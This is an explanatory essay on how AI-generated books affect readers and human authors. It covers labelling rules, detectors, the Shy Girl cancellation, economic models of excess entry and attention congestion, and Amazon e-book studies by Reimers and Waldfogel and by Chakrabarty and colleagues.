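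Governments can make labels compulsory. China has required them on generated content since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of generative tools to mark their output in a form software can read. But its requirement to tell readers that text was generated covers only writing meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a romance novel would not need a label.

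Compulsory labels on generated work cost human authors nothing, but they can leave people who honestly label their generated work worse off than those who don't. Suppose a reader values human novels at $10 and generated ones at $6, and is choosing among 100 equally enjoyable novels, half of them human. Without labels, she pays $8 for any of them. If the makers of 20 generated novels obey a labelling law and the makers of the other 30 ignore it, she pays $6 for a labelled novel and $8.50 for an unlabelled one, because 50 of the 80 unlabelled novels are human. Human authors gain 50 cents a copy, but so do the makers who broke the law, while those who obeyed it lose $2.

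Lawmakers would also have to decide how much AI text requires a label. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 17.1 percent of the books in their sample contained "light" AI text, meaning up to a quarter of the book. Giving those books the same label as fully generated ones would mislead readers in a different way.

Certificates let authors state that their work is human-made. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched a "Human Authored" mark in 2025, which authors obtain by declaring that a person wrote the text. Minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, don't disqualify a book. Authors whose readers care about origin have good reason to apply, and the form is easy to complete. But it is just as easy for a liar, so by Spence's reasoning the mark is weak evidence of human authorship unless lying carries a risk. If the mark brings in $500 of extra sales and exposure would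 cost a liar $5,000, lying is profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. The Guild could raise that chance by inspecting drafts or interviewing authors, but honest applicants would then have to spend more time and perhaps money.

Tests can also give bad sellers something to advertise. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study that simulated a lemons market for AI systems, notes that some unreliable systems score well on outside tests, and their sellers readily publish the scores. Similarly, someone whose generated novel happens to pass a detector can post the result on the sales page.

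Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that shows which device or program made it and how people later edited it. Under the main standard, C2PA, the camera or program adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect tampering. Some camera makers, software companies and news organizations have adopted it voluntarily. A news photographer may have to buy a new camera and give up some privacy to use it. The record is hard to forge but easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Most files have no record, so its absence proves little. Someone can also photograph a generated picture on a good screen, which produces an authentic record of a real photograph. Text is even harder to protect, because someone can type out a generated chapter even in a program that logs every keystroke.

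Detectors work without the maker's cooperation, which is why publishers and platforms like them. The music service Deezer, for example, tags generated tracks itself. Most people are bad at recognizing generated text. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55 percent. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, at least with non-fiction.

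Software can do better still. Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram 3.3, a detector released in May 2026. They report that in an evaluation on 566,745 texts, it wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of the human texts and missed 0.14 percent of the AI ones. They say several independent research groups have audited Pangram, but don't attribute these figures to any of them.

Even such low error rates would harm some authors in a large market. If half of Amazon's 300,000 new e-books a month were human and the rest generated, the detector would wrongly flag about 60 human books every month and miss about 210 generated ones. Splitting each book into many passages, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, also raises the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the book. If a human novel had 300 passages and each had an independent 0.04 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be an 11 percent chance of at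 least one. A single flagged passage is therefore weak evidence that a book was generated, but false alarms in a quarter of the passages would be extraordinarily unlikely unless something about the author's style repeatedly triggered them.

The published rates may also overstate how well a detector works against determined cheats. Dibia notes that accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. A person who wants to evade detection can rewrite the draft, run it through the detector and repeat until the score is low enough. An honest author is unaffected unless the detector wrongly flags her work, and then she has to prove that she didn't use AI.

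### The case of Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel Shy Girl in February 2025. It received good early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette, one of the largest publishers, released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for the following spring.

Readers had been complaining for months about the book's prose and lack of depth, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). A YouTube video calling it AI slop reached 1.2 million views, and a detection company rated the manuscript 78 percent machine-generated, according to Writeo's *Hachette Pulled a Novel Over AI Accusations. Here Is What Actually Happened* (2026). In March 2026 The New York Times took evidence of AI use to Hachette, which cancelled the American edition a day later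 and discontinued the British one. By then Ballard had sold almost 2,000 copies in Britain, Glynn reported for the BBC in *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*.

Ordinary checks on quality had not revealed the book's origin. Readers had bought and rated it for more than a year, and a professional publisher had acquired it. Readers first became suspicious because of the flat prose, but an author can write flat prose without help. Hachette had accepted that prose before the accusations, so the deal ended because of doubt about the book's origin.

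Ballard denies using AI to write the novel. She told The New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it, according to For Reading Addicts' *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (2026). A detector can't settle this because it can only assess the text, not who produced it. A score of 78 percent would fit an author who generated most of the book, but it might also fit an editor who ran a human draft through a chatbot. If Ballard's account is right, she too was a buyer who couldn't tell who had done the work, and she could have signed a false "Human Authored" declaration in good faith.

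## Crowding: more works competing for the same attention and money

Our novelist could lose income to generated books even if every reader could see at a glance how good a novel was and who had written it. Hachette would then have had no scandal over Shy Girl, and bad novels could not drag down the price of good ones. But readers have limited time and money for books, and some might spend both on a generated novel they preferred.

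### Sales taken from other authors

Economists call it business stealing when a new product reduces existing sellers' sales. Suppose a generated romance costs $50 to make and sells 100 copies, each earning its maker $1.79. Ninety of the buyers would otherwise have bought another romance, and ten would have bought nothing. The maker takes in $179 and makes a profit of $129, but other authors lose $161. Authors' combined income therefore rises by only $18, which is less than the $50 spent making the book.

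Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, turned this gap into a general result. They considered a market in which every firm must pay a set-up cost to enter, and compared the number of firms that would enter with the number that would make buyers and sellers jointly best off. For identical products, the comparison rests on this formula:

gain to society from one more firm = its own profit − (number of firms × sales each one loses × margin per sale)

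The margin is the price minus the cost of supplying one more copy. A firm deciding whether to enter considers only its own profit and ignores the margin other firms lose on the sales it takes from them. Too many firms therefore enter whenever newcomers reduce other firms' sales and prices exceed the cost of another copy. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven firms enter a market where three would be best. With a lower set-up cost, 26 enter where eight would be best. The excess entry wastes only 7.8 percent of the market's potential surplus in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second.

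Novels aren't identical, though, and variety has the opposite effect. The ninety readers who switched presumably liked the new romance better. If each got 50 cents' worth of extra enjoyment from it, that adds $45 to the $18, for a total of $63, so the book was worth its $50. Its maker doesn't collect that $45, so makers may also produce too few books. Mankiw and Whinston show that either effect can be larger, depending on what buyers want. A newcomer can also increase other authors' sales, as when a hit vampire romance leads its readers to look for similar books. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) finds that too few firms enter in that case.

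Generative tools cut the set-up cost. Mankiw and Whinston prove that as this cost approaches zero, the waste from surplus firms disappears, even if their number grows without limit. But the proof holds only if competition pushes prices down to the cost of making another copy. When they assume instead that a cartel keeps prices up, firms keep entering until set-up costs use up all the profit, however small each firm's set-up cost is.

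E-books resemble the cartel in one respect, since a $2.99 price is about ten times the 30-cent cost of delivery. Suppose readers pay authors $1 million a year in total, however many novels there are, and every novel gets an equal share. That would cover the cost of making 50 novels at $20,000 each or 20,000 novels at $50 each. The makers spend $1 million either way, but income per novel falls from $20,000 to $50. Dilution is this fall in earnings per work, which happens when the number of works grows faster than the money available. Real novels don't get equal shares, so an unusually popular one could still recover a $20,000 production cost.

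The theory gives our novelist less support than it may seem to. When a reader buys someone else's book instead of hers, the other author gains the income she loses, and the reader is happier. Mankiw and Whinston count only the cost of making the surplus books as waste. A policy that prevented this waste might protect her income, but the main argument for protecting it has to be something else, such as fairness or a wish to keep human novelists in work.

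### Listings that nobody looks at

Authors can also harm each other without competing for the same sale. *Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) models junk mail and telemarketing, treating a recipient's attention as a shared resource that any sender can use. The model assumes that senders sell unrelated things, so none takes another's customers. Senders still hurt each other, because each extra message makes the recipient less likely to open any of the others. This harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision. A generated gardening guide could harm a romance novelist in this way if both appeared in the same list of new releases.

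When recipients open only some of their messages, senders keep adding more until, for the least profitable sender,

(messages opened ÷ messages sent) × profit if opened = cost of sending

Suppose readers in a bookshop look at 1,000 new titles a month, and each title they look at earns $500. If a title costs $50 to make, makers will keep adding titles until there are 10,000 and each has a one in ten chance of being looked at. If the cost falls to $5 and readers still look at only 1,000, makers will keep adding titles until there are 100,000 and each has a one in a hundred chance. A novel that costs $20,000 to write would then have to earn $2 million when readers look at it to break even on average, up from $200,000 before.

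Readers may also look at fewer titles. In Anderson and de Palma's model, the recipient keeps opening messages until the average benefit no longer justifies the effort of opening another. If the added messages are worse than the old ones, the average falls and she opens fewer. Readers who have tried several dull novels by unknown authors might similarly stick to authors they already know, which would hurt newcomers most.

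A small charge for sending helps in this situation by driving out the least profitable senders, which gives the remaining messages a better chance of getting attention. If the lost messages were also the least useful, the recipient opens more of what is left. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, adds that costlier sending shifts the work of screening from receivers to senders, who know what their messages contain. Authors have less of this advantage because they can't predict whether readers will like a book, though they do know whether they generated it in 45 minutes.

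A charge removes the least profitable titles, which may not be the ones readers value least. A $100 listing fee would still leave about $300 of profit on a generated novel that cost $50 and sold 250 copies, but a poet whose first collection sold 40 copies would lose money. Anderson and de Palma describe an extreme case they call "Gresham's law of junk mail". If the messages that are most profitable for senders are the ones recipients like least, they drive out the better ones, and recipients may then stop opening any messages.

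A company that controls access to readers has reason to limit clutter. In the model, a profit-seeking gatekeeper charges senders enough to eliminate congestion, because a sender will pay twice as much for certain attention as for a 50 percent chance of it. Amazon also stands to lose if shoppers give up looking. But it earns a commission whoever makes the sale, so it has much less reason to worry about one book taking sales from another. Authors who want Amazon to limit generated novels can therefore expect more help when those novels annoy readers than when readers enjoy them.

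*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* applies the idea of congestion directly to generated content. In its model, a consumer's benefit from a work is

taste for quality × quality − price − β × ln(1 + η × volume of generated works)

β (beta) measures how much clutter bothers consumers, η (eta) sets the scale, and the logarithm makes each added work matter a little less than the one before. More generated content always raises total welfare when β is 0.5, but lowers it sharply when β is 2.5 or more. Whether the flood does harm therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to observe. The formula also assumes that only generated works cause clutter, so a million extra human novels would cause none. This makes the model a poor guide to whether the problem is AI or simply quantity.

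### Why more attempts can pay off

Recorded music after 1999 offers a more hopeful precedent for a larger supply of works. Worldwide revenue fell by 70 percent, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 because digital technology had made recording, promotion and distribution much cheaper. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) estimates how much listeners gained from the extra music.

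The value of releasing more music depends on how well record labels can predict success. Imagine a label that has 300 demo recordings and can afford to release 100. If it could rank them perfectly, the other 200 would all be worse than the worst one it released, and nobody would miss them much. If it has to guess, some of the 200 would have been hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel compare cheaper entry to taking more draws from an urn. The more unpredictable the draws are, the more the extra ones are worth.

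To measure this, Aguiar and Waldfogel tried to predict how well songs released in 2011 would do in the United States from facts such as the artist's past sales and record label. Their main model explained about a third of the differences in success. They then assumed that when costs were high, only the most promising third of these songs would have come out. On that assumption, the other two thirds added about $10.1 million to American listeners' consumer surplus in 2011. If labels could have predicted success perfectly, the figure would have been only $0.5 million. They trust this ratio of nearly 20 to 1 more than either dollar figure because it hardly changes with their assumptions about demand.

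Their calculation assumes listeners can choose from every song on sale, and it subtracts nothing for the time spent searching. They acknowledge that more releases should make discovery harder. But new artists and independent labels took a growing share of the bestsellers, so listeners were evidently finding some of the unlikely hits. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* points to internet radio and online reviews as new ways of finding music. These better ways of sorting through music arrived along with the extra releases, which may not happen every time.

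Generative tools make releases cheaper, but Reimers and Waldfogel point out that language models can also change how good the works are, since they give some writing ability to people who had little and may help skilled writers too.

### A thousand works, then four thousand more

A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 1,000 human works have quality scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 23 of them score above 2, which we can call excellent. Adding 4,000 generated works with the same spread but a mean of −1 lowers the overall average to −0.8, but it also adds about five excellent works, for a total of about 28.

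A reader who can go straight to the excellent works has more to choose from. Someone who picks at random is much worse off, because the chance of getting an excellent work has fallen from 2.3 percent to 0.6 percent. She would have to try about 178 works, on average, to find one, compared with 44 before the flood.

Most readers are somewhere in between, and even a crude filter helps them a lot. If the shop hid 95 percent of the works that scored below 0, about 1,330 works would remain, and 2.1 percent of them would be excellent. That is nearly as good as the unfiltered shop before the flood, though filtering that shop the same way would have raised the share to 4.3 percent. Whether the flood helps or harms readers therefore depends on how well they can search.

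Human makers lose something even if the search is perfect. The table shows what happens when readers ignore every work below a certain score.

| Lowest score readers accept | Human works | Generated works | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 635 | 44% |
| 1 | 159 | 91 | 64% |
| 2 | 23 | 5 | 81% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 91% |

If readers spend a fixed amount and divide it equally among the works they accept, human makers lose 19 percent of their income when readers accept only excellent work. They lose 56 percent when readers accept anything above 0, and 80 percent when readers pick at random. Good sorting thus protects the best human makers but does little for the merely competent ones. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* predicts a similar "middle-class hollow", in which people who are only slightly better than the tools disappear from the market because their extra quality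 doesn't earn enough to cover the extra cost of human work.

These results depend on the mean and spread of the generated works' quality. If the mean rose from −1 to −0.5, the number of excellent works would rise from five to about 25. If the mean stayed at −1 but the spread were half as wide, practically none would be excellent, and readers looking for excellence would get only clutter. A tool that produces thousands of equally passable novels therefore does little for these readers, however many people use it. The argument for more attempts holds only if generated works vary enough in quality that a few turn out far better than the rest.

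### When better generated content helps

In the calculation above, better generated works help readers but take more income from human makers. A model by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu, published in the Journal of Marketing Research in 2026, has a more optimistic result for professionals. According to the University of Florida, it follows a content market as generative tools improve from producing slop to producing expert work.

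Weak tools let novices post so much barely acceptable work that it congests the recommendation system. Some consumers may then give up on the platform. If they do, professionals get a smaller share of a smaller audience, and the consumers who leave miss work they would have enjoyed. Completely useless content would probably do less damage, since recommendation systems could reject it easily and fewer novices would bother to post it.

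Better tools change this in two ways. The novices' work becomes worth watching, and professionals can use the tools to improve work that was already good. Some invented numbers show how this could play out on a video site that recommends videos at random. Say the site has 100 professional videos worth 10 points each to a viewer, and that a visit is worthwhile if the average is at least 5:

- Novices add 300 videos worth 3 points each. The average falls to 4.75, so viewers leave and everyone loses.
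- The tools improve until novices' videos are worth 9 points and professionals' videos 14. The average rises to 10.25, which is better for viewers than before the novices arrived.

Even in the better case, professionals make only a quarter of the videos that viewers see. With better tools, they still come out ahead only if the audience grows a great deal, the site recommends their videos more often, or they earn more per view for better work.

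The professionals who benefit are those who adopt the tools. Zou advises them to use generative AI in their work while watching how audiences react. Our novelist might earn more by following this advice, but if AI did a substantial part of the writing, her books would no longer be human work. Professional authors could prosper while human novels continued to lose attention and sales.

If every generated work in the market of 5,000 carried a label, a reader could choose only from the 1,000 human works and get back to a 2.3 percent chance of an excellent pick. She would miss the five excellent generated works but waste far less time. Labels would remove the congestion that Zou and his colleagues worry about, if makers apply them. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, note that platforms often back up labeling rules with penalties and imperfect detection.

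But a label can't prevent business stealing, as artists on the stock-image marketplace found. Because it shows only a work's origin, it also becomes less useful for finding good work as the tools improve, and stops helping once generated works are as good as human ones. It may even put readers off professionals who use AI well.

### Would human makers stop leaving?

Crowding out happens when human makers produce less or quit because generated works compete with theirs. Some people expect it to stop by itself. Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, borrows the argument from a 1980 paper on financial markets by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If share prices already reflected everything worth knowing, research would bring no profit and nobody would pay for it. But without research, prices could not reflect new information, so some traders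 must be able to profit from doing it.

Li applies the same reasoning to creative work. If generators supplied everything people wanted at almost no cost, humans would have no reason to make anything new. The generators would then have only old material to learn from, and their work would grow stale. This would give human makers an opening again, so the market should settle at a point where both survive. (Li let ChatGPT write the main explanation of the analogy.)

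The argument is most convincing where information must be current. A model can't report on yesterday's council meeting unless somebody supplies the facts, and in 2023 OpenAI agreed a two-year news-sharing deal with the Associated Press. But the facts needn't come from a journalist's article. Li's paper quotes a report that News Corp Australia was using generative AI and a team of four to produce 3,000 articles a week on subjects such as weather, fuel prices and traffic. This information can come straight from weather stations, petrol companies and road sensors.

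Generated fiction depends even less on new human work. A model that has learned from two centuries of love stories doesn't need this year's novels to write another, and it can learn current slang from ordinary conversation online. Developers can also learn which generated stories readers finish, buy or recommend, and use that to improve the next model, whereas Li assumes that generators only imitate what humans have already made. Tastes would still change, and a human writer might notice first, but this is a much smaller role than supplying everything new.

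Someone would also have to pay the writer who noticed. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders profit from their research before prices reflect it. A novelist who invents a new kind of romance has a similar advantage only until others imitate it, and generative tools can shorten that time to days. Every AI company might benefit from her invention while hoping that another would pay for it. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models one solution, in which a platform gives part of its revenue from generative AI to creators who let its generator use their work. Without such an arrangement, people who make new work could go unpaid even if generators badly needed it.

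There is evidence that human creators withdraw from a site and that they can be drawn back. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* examined two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. This suggests that some creators respond to how a platform treats them. Li's argument depends on creators waiting for generated art to become stale, but these creators did not wait for that. Artists who leave one site may continue to work elsewhere.

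Returning is harder for people who have given up the work altogether. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* simulates a market in which incomes fall faster than people can learn new skills, so the market temporarily collapses before some human makers recover. The researchers chose settings under which some but not all makers would survive, so that survival is not evidence for Li's view. The delay is plausible, though. An illustrator who retrains as a nurse may not return when demand picks up five years later, and students who saw her leave may never have entered the field.

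Li's argument also rules out only the complete disappearance of human makers. If generators needed 1,000 new human novels a year to keep their output fresh, the market could settle at about that many, even if tens of thousands of novelists had made a living before.

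## Evidence from books

Two research teams have measured the flood of generated books on Amazon. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers have gained from it, while Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that it has reduced what human novelists earn per book. They can both be right, although the evidence for the novelists' loss is weaker than some news reports suggest.

### What arrived, and who wrote it

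Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon for new English-language e-books in each of 30 categories, month by month from 2020 to 2025, and found about ten million. They drew a random sample of 331,360 and weighted it to represent the whole.

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the researchers used the number of ratings each book had as a measure of how many people read it. Older books have had longer to attract ratings, so the researchers checked every book twice, in February and April 2026, worked out how fast ratings build up at each age, and projected each total to six years after release. For earlier e-books, the correlation between ratings and estimated sales reached 0.6 about seven months after publication (1 would be a perfect match). Ratings are therefore a decent guide for large groups of books but a rough one for any single title.

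They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram, the detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used. They counted a book as containing AI text unless Pangram judged its preview fully human. Applying the detected share to each year's total gives these numbers:

| Year | New e-books | With AI text | Without AI text | Readers' gain from the books with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
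| 2022 | 1.29 million | almost none | 1.29 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 0.41 million | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 0.62 million | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 1.62 million | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

Books with AI text account for about nine tenths of the growth since 2022, and in 2025 they made up more than half of all releases. Growth varied widely by genre. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many travel books as the busiest month of 2022, five times as many self-help books and three times as many romances, but only 1.3 times as many literature and fiction titles. Religious books may also have had a large influx. Rogelberg reports that the detection company Originality.AI flagged 63 percent of more than 2,000 such books published on Amazon over the previous 12 months.

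Books with AI text attracted 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower. As their share of releases grew, the average quality of new books fell, while the average for human-written books stayed about level. The larger number of new books still improved the middle of the market. In each category, the 500th-best book of a month now has more readers than the 500th-best used to have, but the top 200 are so far not measurably more popular than they were before the flood of generated books.

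Much of the gap in quality arises because weaker and less experienced authors are more likely to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors' careers in eight small subcategories, such as world history and romantasy (romance with a fantasy setting). Over 40 percent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by established authors. Among established authors, the less popular ones used it more. When the researchers compared books by the same author, those with AI text still attracted about 29 percent fewer ratings in 2025. This accounts for less than two fifths of the raw gap, and the rest reflects which authors adopted AI. The same-author gap has been shrinking, apparently because the tools have improved, since authors' experience with AI made no clear difference.

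In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel report that the tenth most prolific author in these subcategories published about 20 books a year from 2015 to 2022 and over 100 in 2025. Publishing many books doesn't by itself bring readers. One author's 456 titles had 37 ratings in total.

Coral Hart's 50,000 reported sales are far better than that. At $1.79 a copy, the novelist's earnings on a $2.99 e-book, they would bring in about $90,000. Her pace was well within Amazon's limit of three new titles a day, which would allow more than 1,000 a year. Her exact use of AI is unclear. 凤凰网 gives 216 as her total number of novels and says she wrote the first 96 without AI, which seems to conflict with the figure of more than 200 in a single year. If that is right, AI produced about 120 of them. According to Slashdot, Hart told The Guardian that she knows authors who hire more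 than a dozen ghostwriters, so AI isn't the only way to publish quickly, though it is much cheaper than a dozen writers.

### What readers gained

To value the extra books, Reimers and Waldfogel compared all of a year's releases with the same releases minus the books with AI text. The last column of the table shows how much those books increased consumer surplus from that year's new releases. The increase for 2025 is 7.2 percent, which is small given that books with AI text make up more than half of the titles.

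The result depends on how readily readers switch from one new book to another. If they see new books as close substitutes, an extra one adds little. Reimers and Waldfogel based their main assumption about substitution on their earlier research on books. Other assumptions gave gains of 3.2 to 9.8 percent for 2025.

In this kind of model, an extra book can never make readers worse off, because they can ignore it without losing anything. The model was therefore bound to produce a gain, so its only finding is the size of that gain. Like the earlier estimate for recorded music, the model doesn't account for the time spent searching.

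In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel gave a much larger figure, writing that language models could raise consumer surplus "by a quarter to a half in steady state". They had not yet tested any books for AI text. They imagined two bookshops, one stocked entirely with books written and published the way they were in 2020–22, and the other with books written and published the way they were in 2023–25. If both shops had the same number of books, readers would be 13 percent worse off in the second because its average book was less popular. If the second shop had twice as many books as the first, readers would be 24 percent better off there, and if it had three times as many, 53 percent.

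The figure of a quarter to a half was therefore a projection that assumed output would stay at two or three times its old level until it had replaced everything on the shelf. It also attributed every difference between the two periods to language models, including any change in what people wrote without them. The May revision addresses a narrower question about existing books, and it can separate those with AI text from the rest.

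The estimates from comparing periods also changed sharply between versions. The NBER summary, published in May, puts the gain from the actual growth in releases at about 5 percent, down from 21 percent in the January version. The estimated gain from a tripling of output fell from 53 percent to about 10 percent. The 7 percent estimate is better supported than any of these, although it covers only one year's new books and leaves out the effort of searching.

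### What novelists earn per book

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at the sellers' side. They drew their 14,419 novels from self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles that never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. They tested full texts, so they could detect AI text outside a book's preview.

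Books with substantial AI text (over a quarter) made up a fifth of the titles but brought in only 11.3 percent of the revenue around their launch. Their share of sales in the sample grew quickly, however, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. By the end of the period, 31 percent of the books newly entering the top 25 sampled books in their genre had substantial AI text. Readers clearly don't ignore all of these books. The bestselling one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000, or about $8 a copy.

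These shares cover sales of self-published novels released since 2023. They exclude older novels and almost everything from traditional publishers, so AI text makes up a smaller share of all fiction sales.

In the most widely reported figures, the cumulative number of novels released grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The number selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by about 54 percent. Rogelberg presents the slower growth in revenue as evidence that AI books took revenue from other authors, and 凤凰网 takes it to mean that each author's income is falling fast.

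But the sample contains no novels from before 2023, so it had very few at the start, and average revenue per novel could fall just because older novels accumulated. Suppose a shop opens with no stock, and authors release 100 novels every quarter without using AI. Each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 novels are selling, of which 1,200 are old. All 1,300 together earn $220,000, or $169 each. The number of novels has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, so revenue per novel has fallen by 83 percent, even though new novels earn as much as they always did.

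The study covers 13 quarters, so the total number of novels released would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number every quarter. The 38-fold figure implies that quarterly releases averaged about three times their starting level, which is still a large increase. The gap between 19.2 and 8.9 doesn't show that anyone's earnings fell.

The researchers also made a comparison that avoids this problem. They compared novels released in 2023 with those released in 2025, using each novel's total revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Among novels that sold at least one copy, average revenue fell in six of the eight genres. It fell in seven when they looked only at novels with no AI text. A glut of poorly selling generated books can't explain the second result, which excludes those books.

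This is the study's best evidence that human authors earn less per book, but it doesn't show that AI caused the fall. Average revenue rose in 2024, for novels with and without AI text, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. AI text was spreading throughout, so if it had been the main influence on earnings, 2024 should have been worse than 2023. Demand may have been strong in 2024 and weak in 2025. With only three years of releases, it is hard to tell a lasting decline from one good year followed by a bad one.

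Some authors switched to AI between 2023 and 2025, and Reimers and Waldfogel found that the less popular ones were the most likely to do so. Their departure should have raised the average for novels written without AI, which makes the fall in that average more striking. If the most successful authors had switched instead, the average would have fallen even if no individual earned less.

### Fantasy novels and Kindle Unlimited

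Chakrabarty and colleagues have two main replies to the suggestion that earnings fell for some other reason. One is that fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which they treat as a single genre, was the exception among the eight genres. Its revenue per novel without AI text rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025. AI text also appeared latest in this genre and was least common there. If readers had been spending less on self-published fiction in general, revenue in this genre should have fallen too.

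That counts against a decline across the whole market. But a boom in fantasy would also have raised its authors' earnings, regardless of how much AI text the genre contained. A single genre can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare genres in a shop that allowed generated novels in some and banned them from others, as the stock-image marketplace did with pictures, but nobody has run that experiment with books.

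The researchers support the fantasy example with a comparison across all genres and months. Novels with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places where few of the released titles had substantial AI text, and about 63 percent where many did. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the list has only 25 places. If generated novels make up more of what is on sale, some will reach the list and push off other books, even if those books sell as many copies as before. A lower rank can still hurt an author by making her book less visible, but it doesn't show how much money she lost.

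Their other reply concerns Amazon's reading subscription, Kindle Unlimited. Novels with no AI text had a larger share of sales than novels with substantial AI text, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available to subscribers. The researchers reason that subscribers choose from a shared pool, so each added book competes directly with the others to be borrowed.

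Another plausible explanation is that subscribers are more willing to try unknown authors because they risk only their time, whereas buyers also risk their money. Unknown authors should therefore do better among subscribers whether or not they use AI, and many of the names on generated novels are new. The comparison also covers only a few genres because it leaves out those with middling availability, and the sales data don't separate borrowing from buying. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show an effect of the subscription, and they call all their market comparisons associational.

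Taken together, these results make dilution a reasonable explanation for part of the fall in earnings. They don't reveal how large that part is.

### How readers can gain while authors earn less

The model behind the 7 percent gain for readers also implies a loss for human authors, although Reimers and Waldfogel don't report one. Suppose that without AI text, people would have read 100 copies of 2025's new books. With the extra books available, they read about 107, of which roughly 12 are copies of books with AI text and 95 are copies of human books. That is a loss of about 5 percent for human authors. The loss is about 9 percent if readers switch between books more readily, and about 3 percent if they switch less readily.

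This is modest business stealing. The loss and the readers' gain come from the same calculation, so the two results don't conflict. The figures cover every kind of book, and the loss could be much larger in a genre such as romance, where releases tripled and readers often look for similar stories.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the popularity of human books stayed about level, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower revenue per human novel. Two differences between the studies may explain this. Reimers and Waldfogel covered everything from cookbooks to law, while Chakrabarty and colleagues covered only self-published fiction. Reimers and Waldfogel also averaged the logarithm of ratings, which mostly reflects the typical book, whereas average revenue depends heavily on a few bestsellers. Suppose 99 novels earn $100 each and one earns $90,000. If the bestseller's revenue halves, average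 revenue falls by 45 percent, even though the other 99 authors earn the same as before.

If something like this happened, the flood may have taken many sales from the most successful self-published authors but very few from the typical one, perhaps because she had few to lose. Neither team has tested this.

Neither study found much evidence that prices fell. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found no significant change in prices in the categories where releases grew fastest. In the sample of genre novels, copies sold grew 7.3-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so the average copy brought in about a fifth more than at the start. The mix of books may have changed, but we wouldn't expect this increase if generated novels had forced everyone to charge less. The evidence from books mostly concerns two of the five things our novelist might lose, earnings and attention.

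Established authors also show little sign of having given up. Those who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards, even after Reimers and Waldfogel adjusted for how long each had been writing. Crowding out would have reduced their output. Some of the increase may come from AI, but only about a tenth of established authors' books contained detectable AI text. Rising output doesn't prove that authors are doing well, since they might write more books to make up for earning less from each one.

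No study has yet tracked individual authors' incomes as generated books have multiplied. Ratings don't show royalties. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what readers spent before Amazon took its share, and they counted each pen name as a separate author, so Coral Hart would count as up to 21 people. Surveys can ask authors about their whole income, but the authors then have to judge what caused any change. The losses that novelists reported in the University of Cambridge's survey, for instance, include income from copywriting and translation. A larger survey of 1,229 mostly self-published authors, which Reimers and Waldfogel cite, covered AI use instead and found that 45 percent were using it to assist with their work in April 2025. Some of them may now earn less from each book but more overall, which neither study could detect.

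### "Market dilution" in court

Falling revenue per book has become an important issue in American copyright law. Authors have sued several AI companies for training models on their books without permission. The companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some unauthorized copying. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use, and the fourth is its effect on the market for the copied work.

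That effect is hard to show in the usual ways. In the first two rulings on books, both from June 2025, the judges noted that the models could not produce free copies of the authors' books, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. They also refused to count the loss of potential licence fees for training as harm. That left market dilution, the theory that training on novels enables people to produce so many competing ones that the originals sell less, even if none of the new novels copies them.

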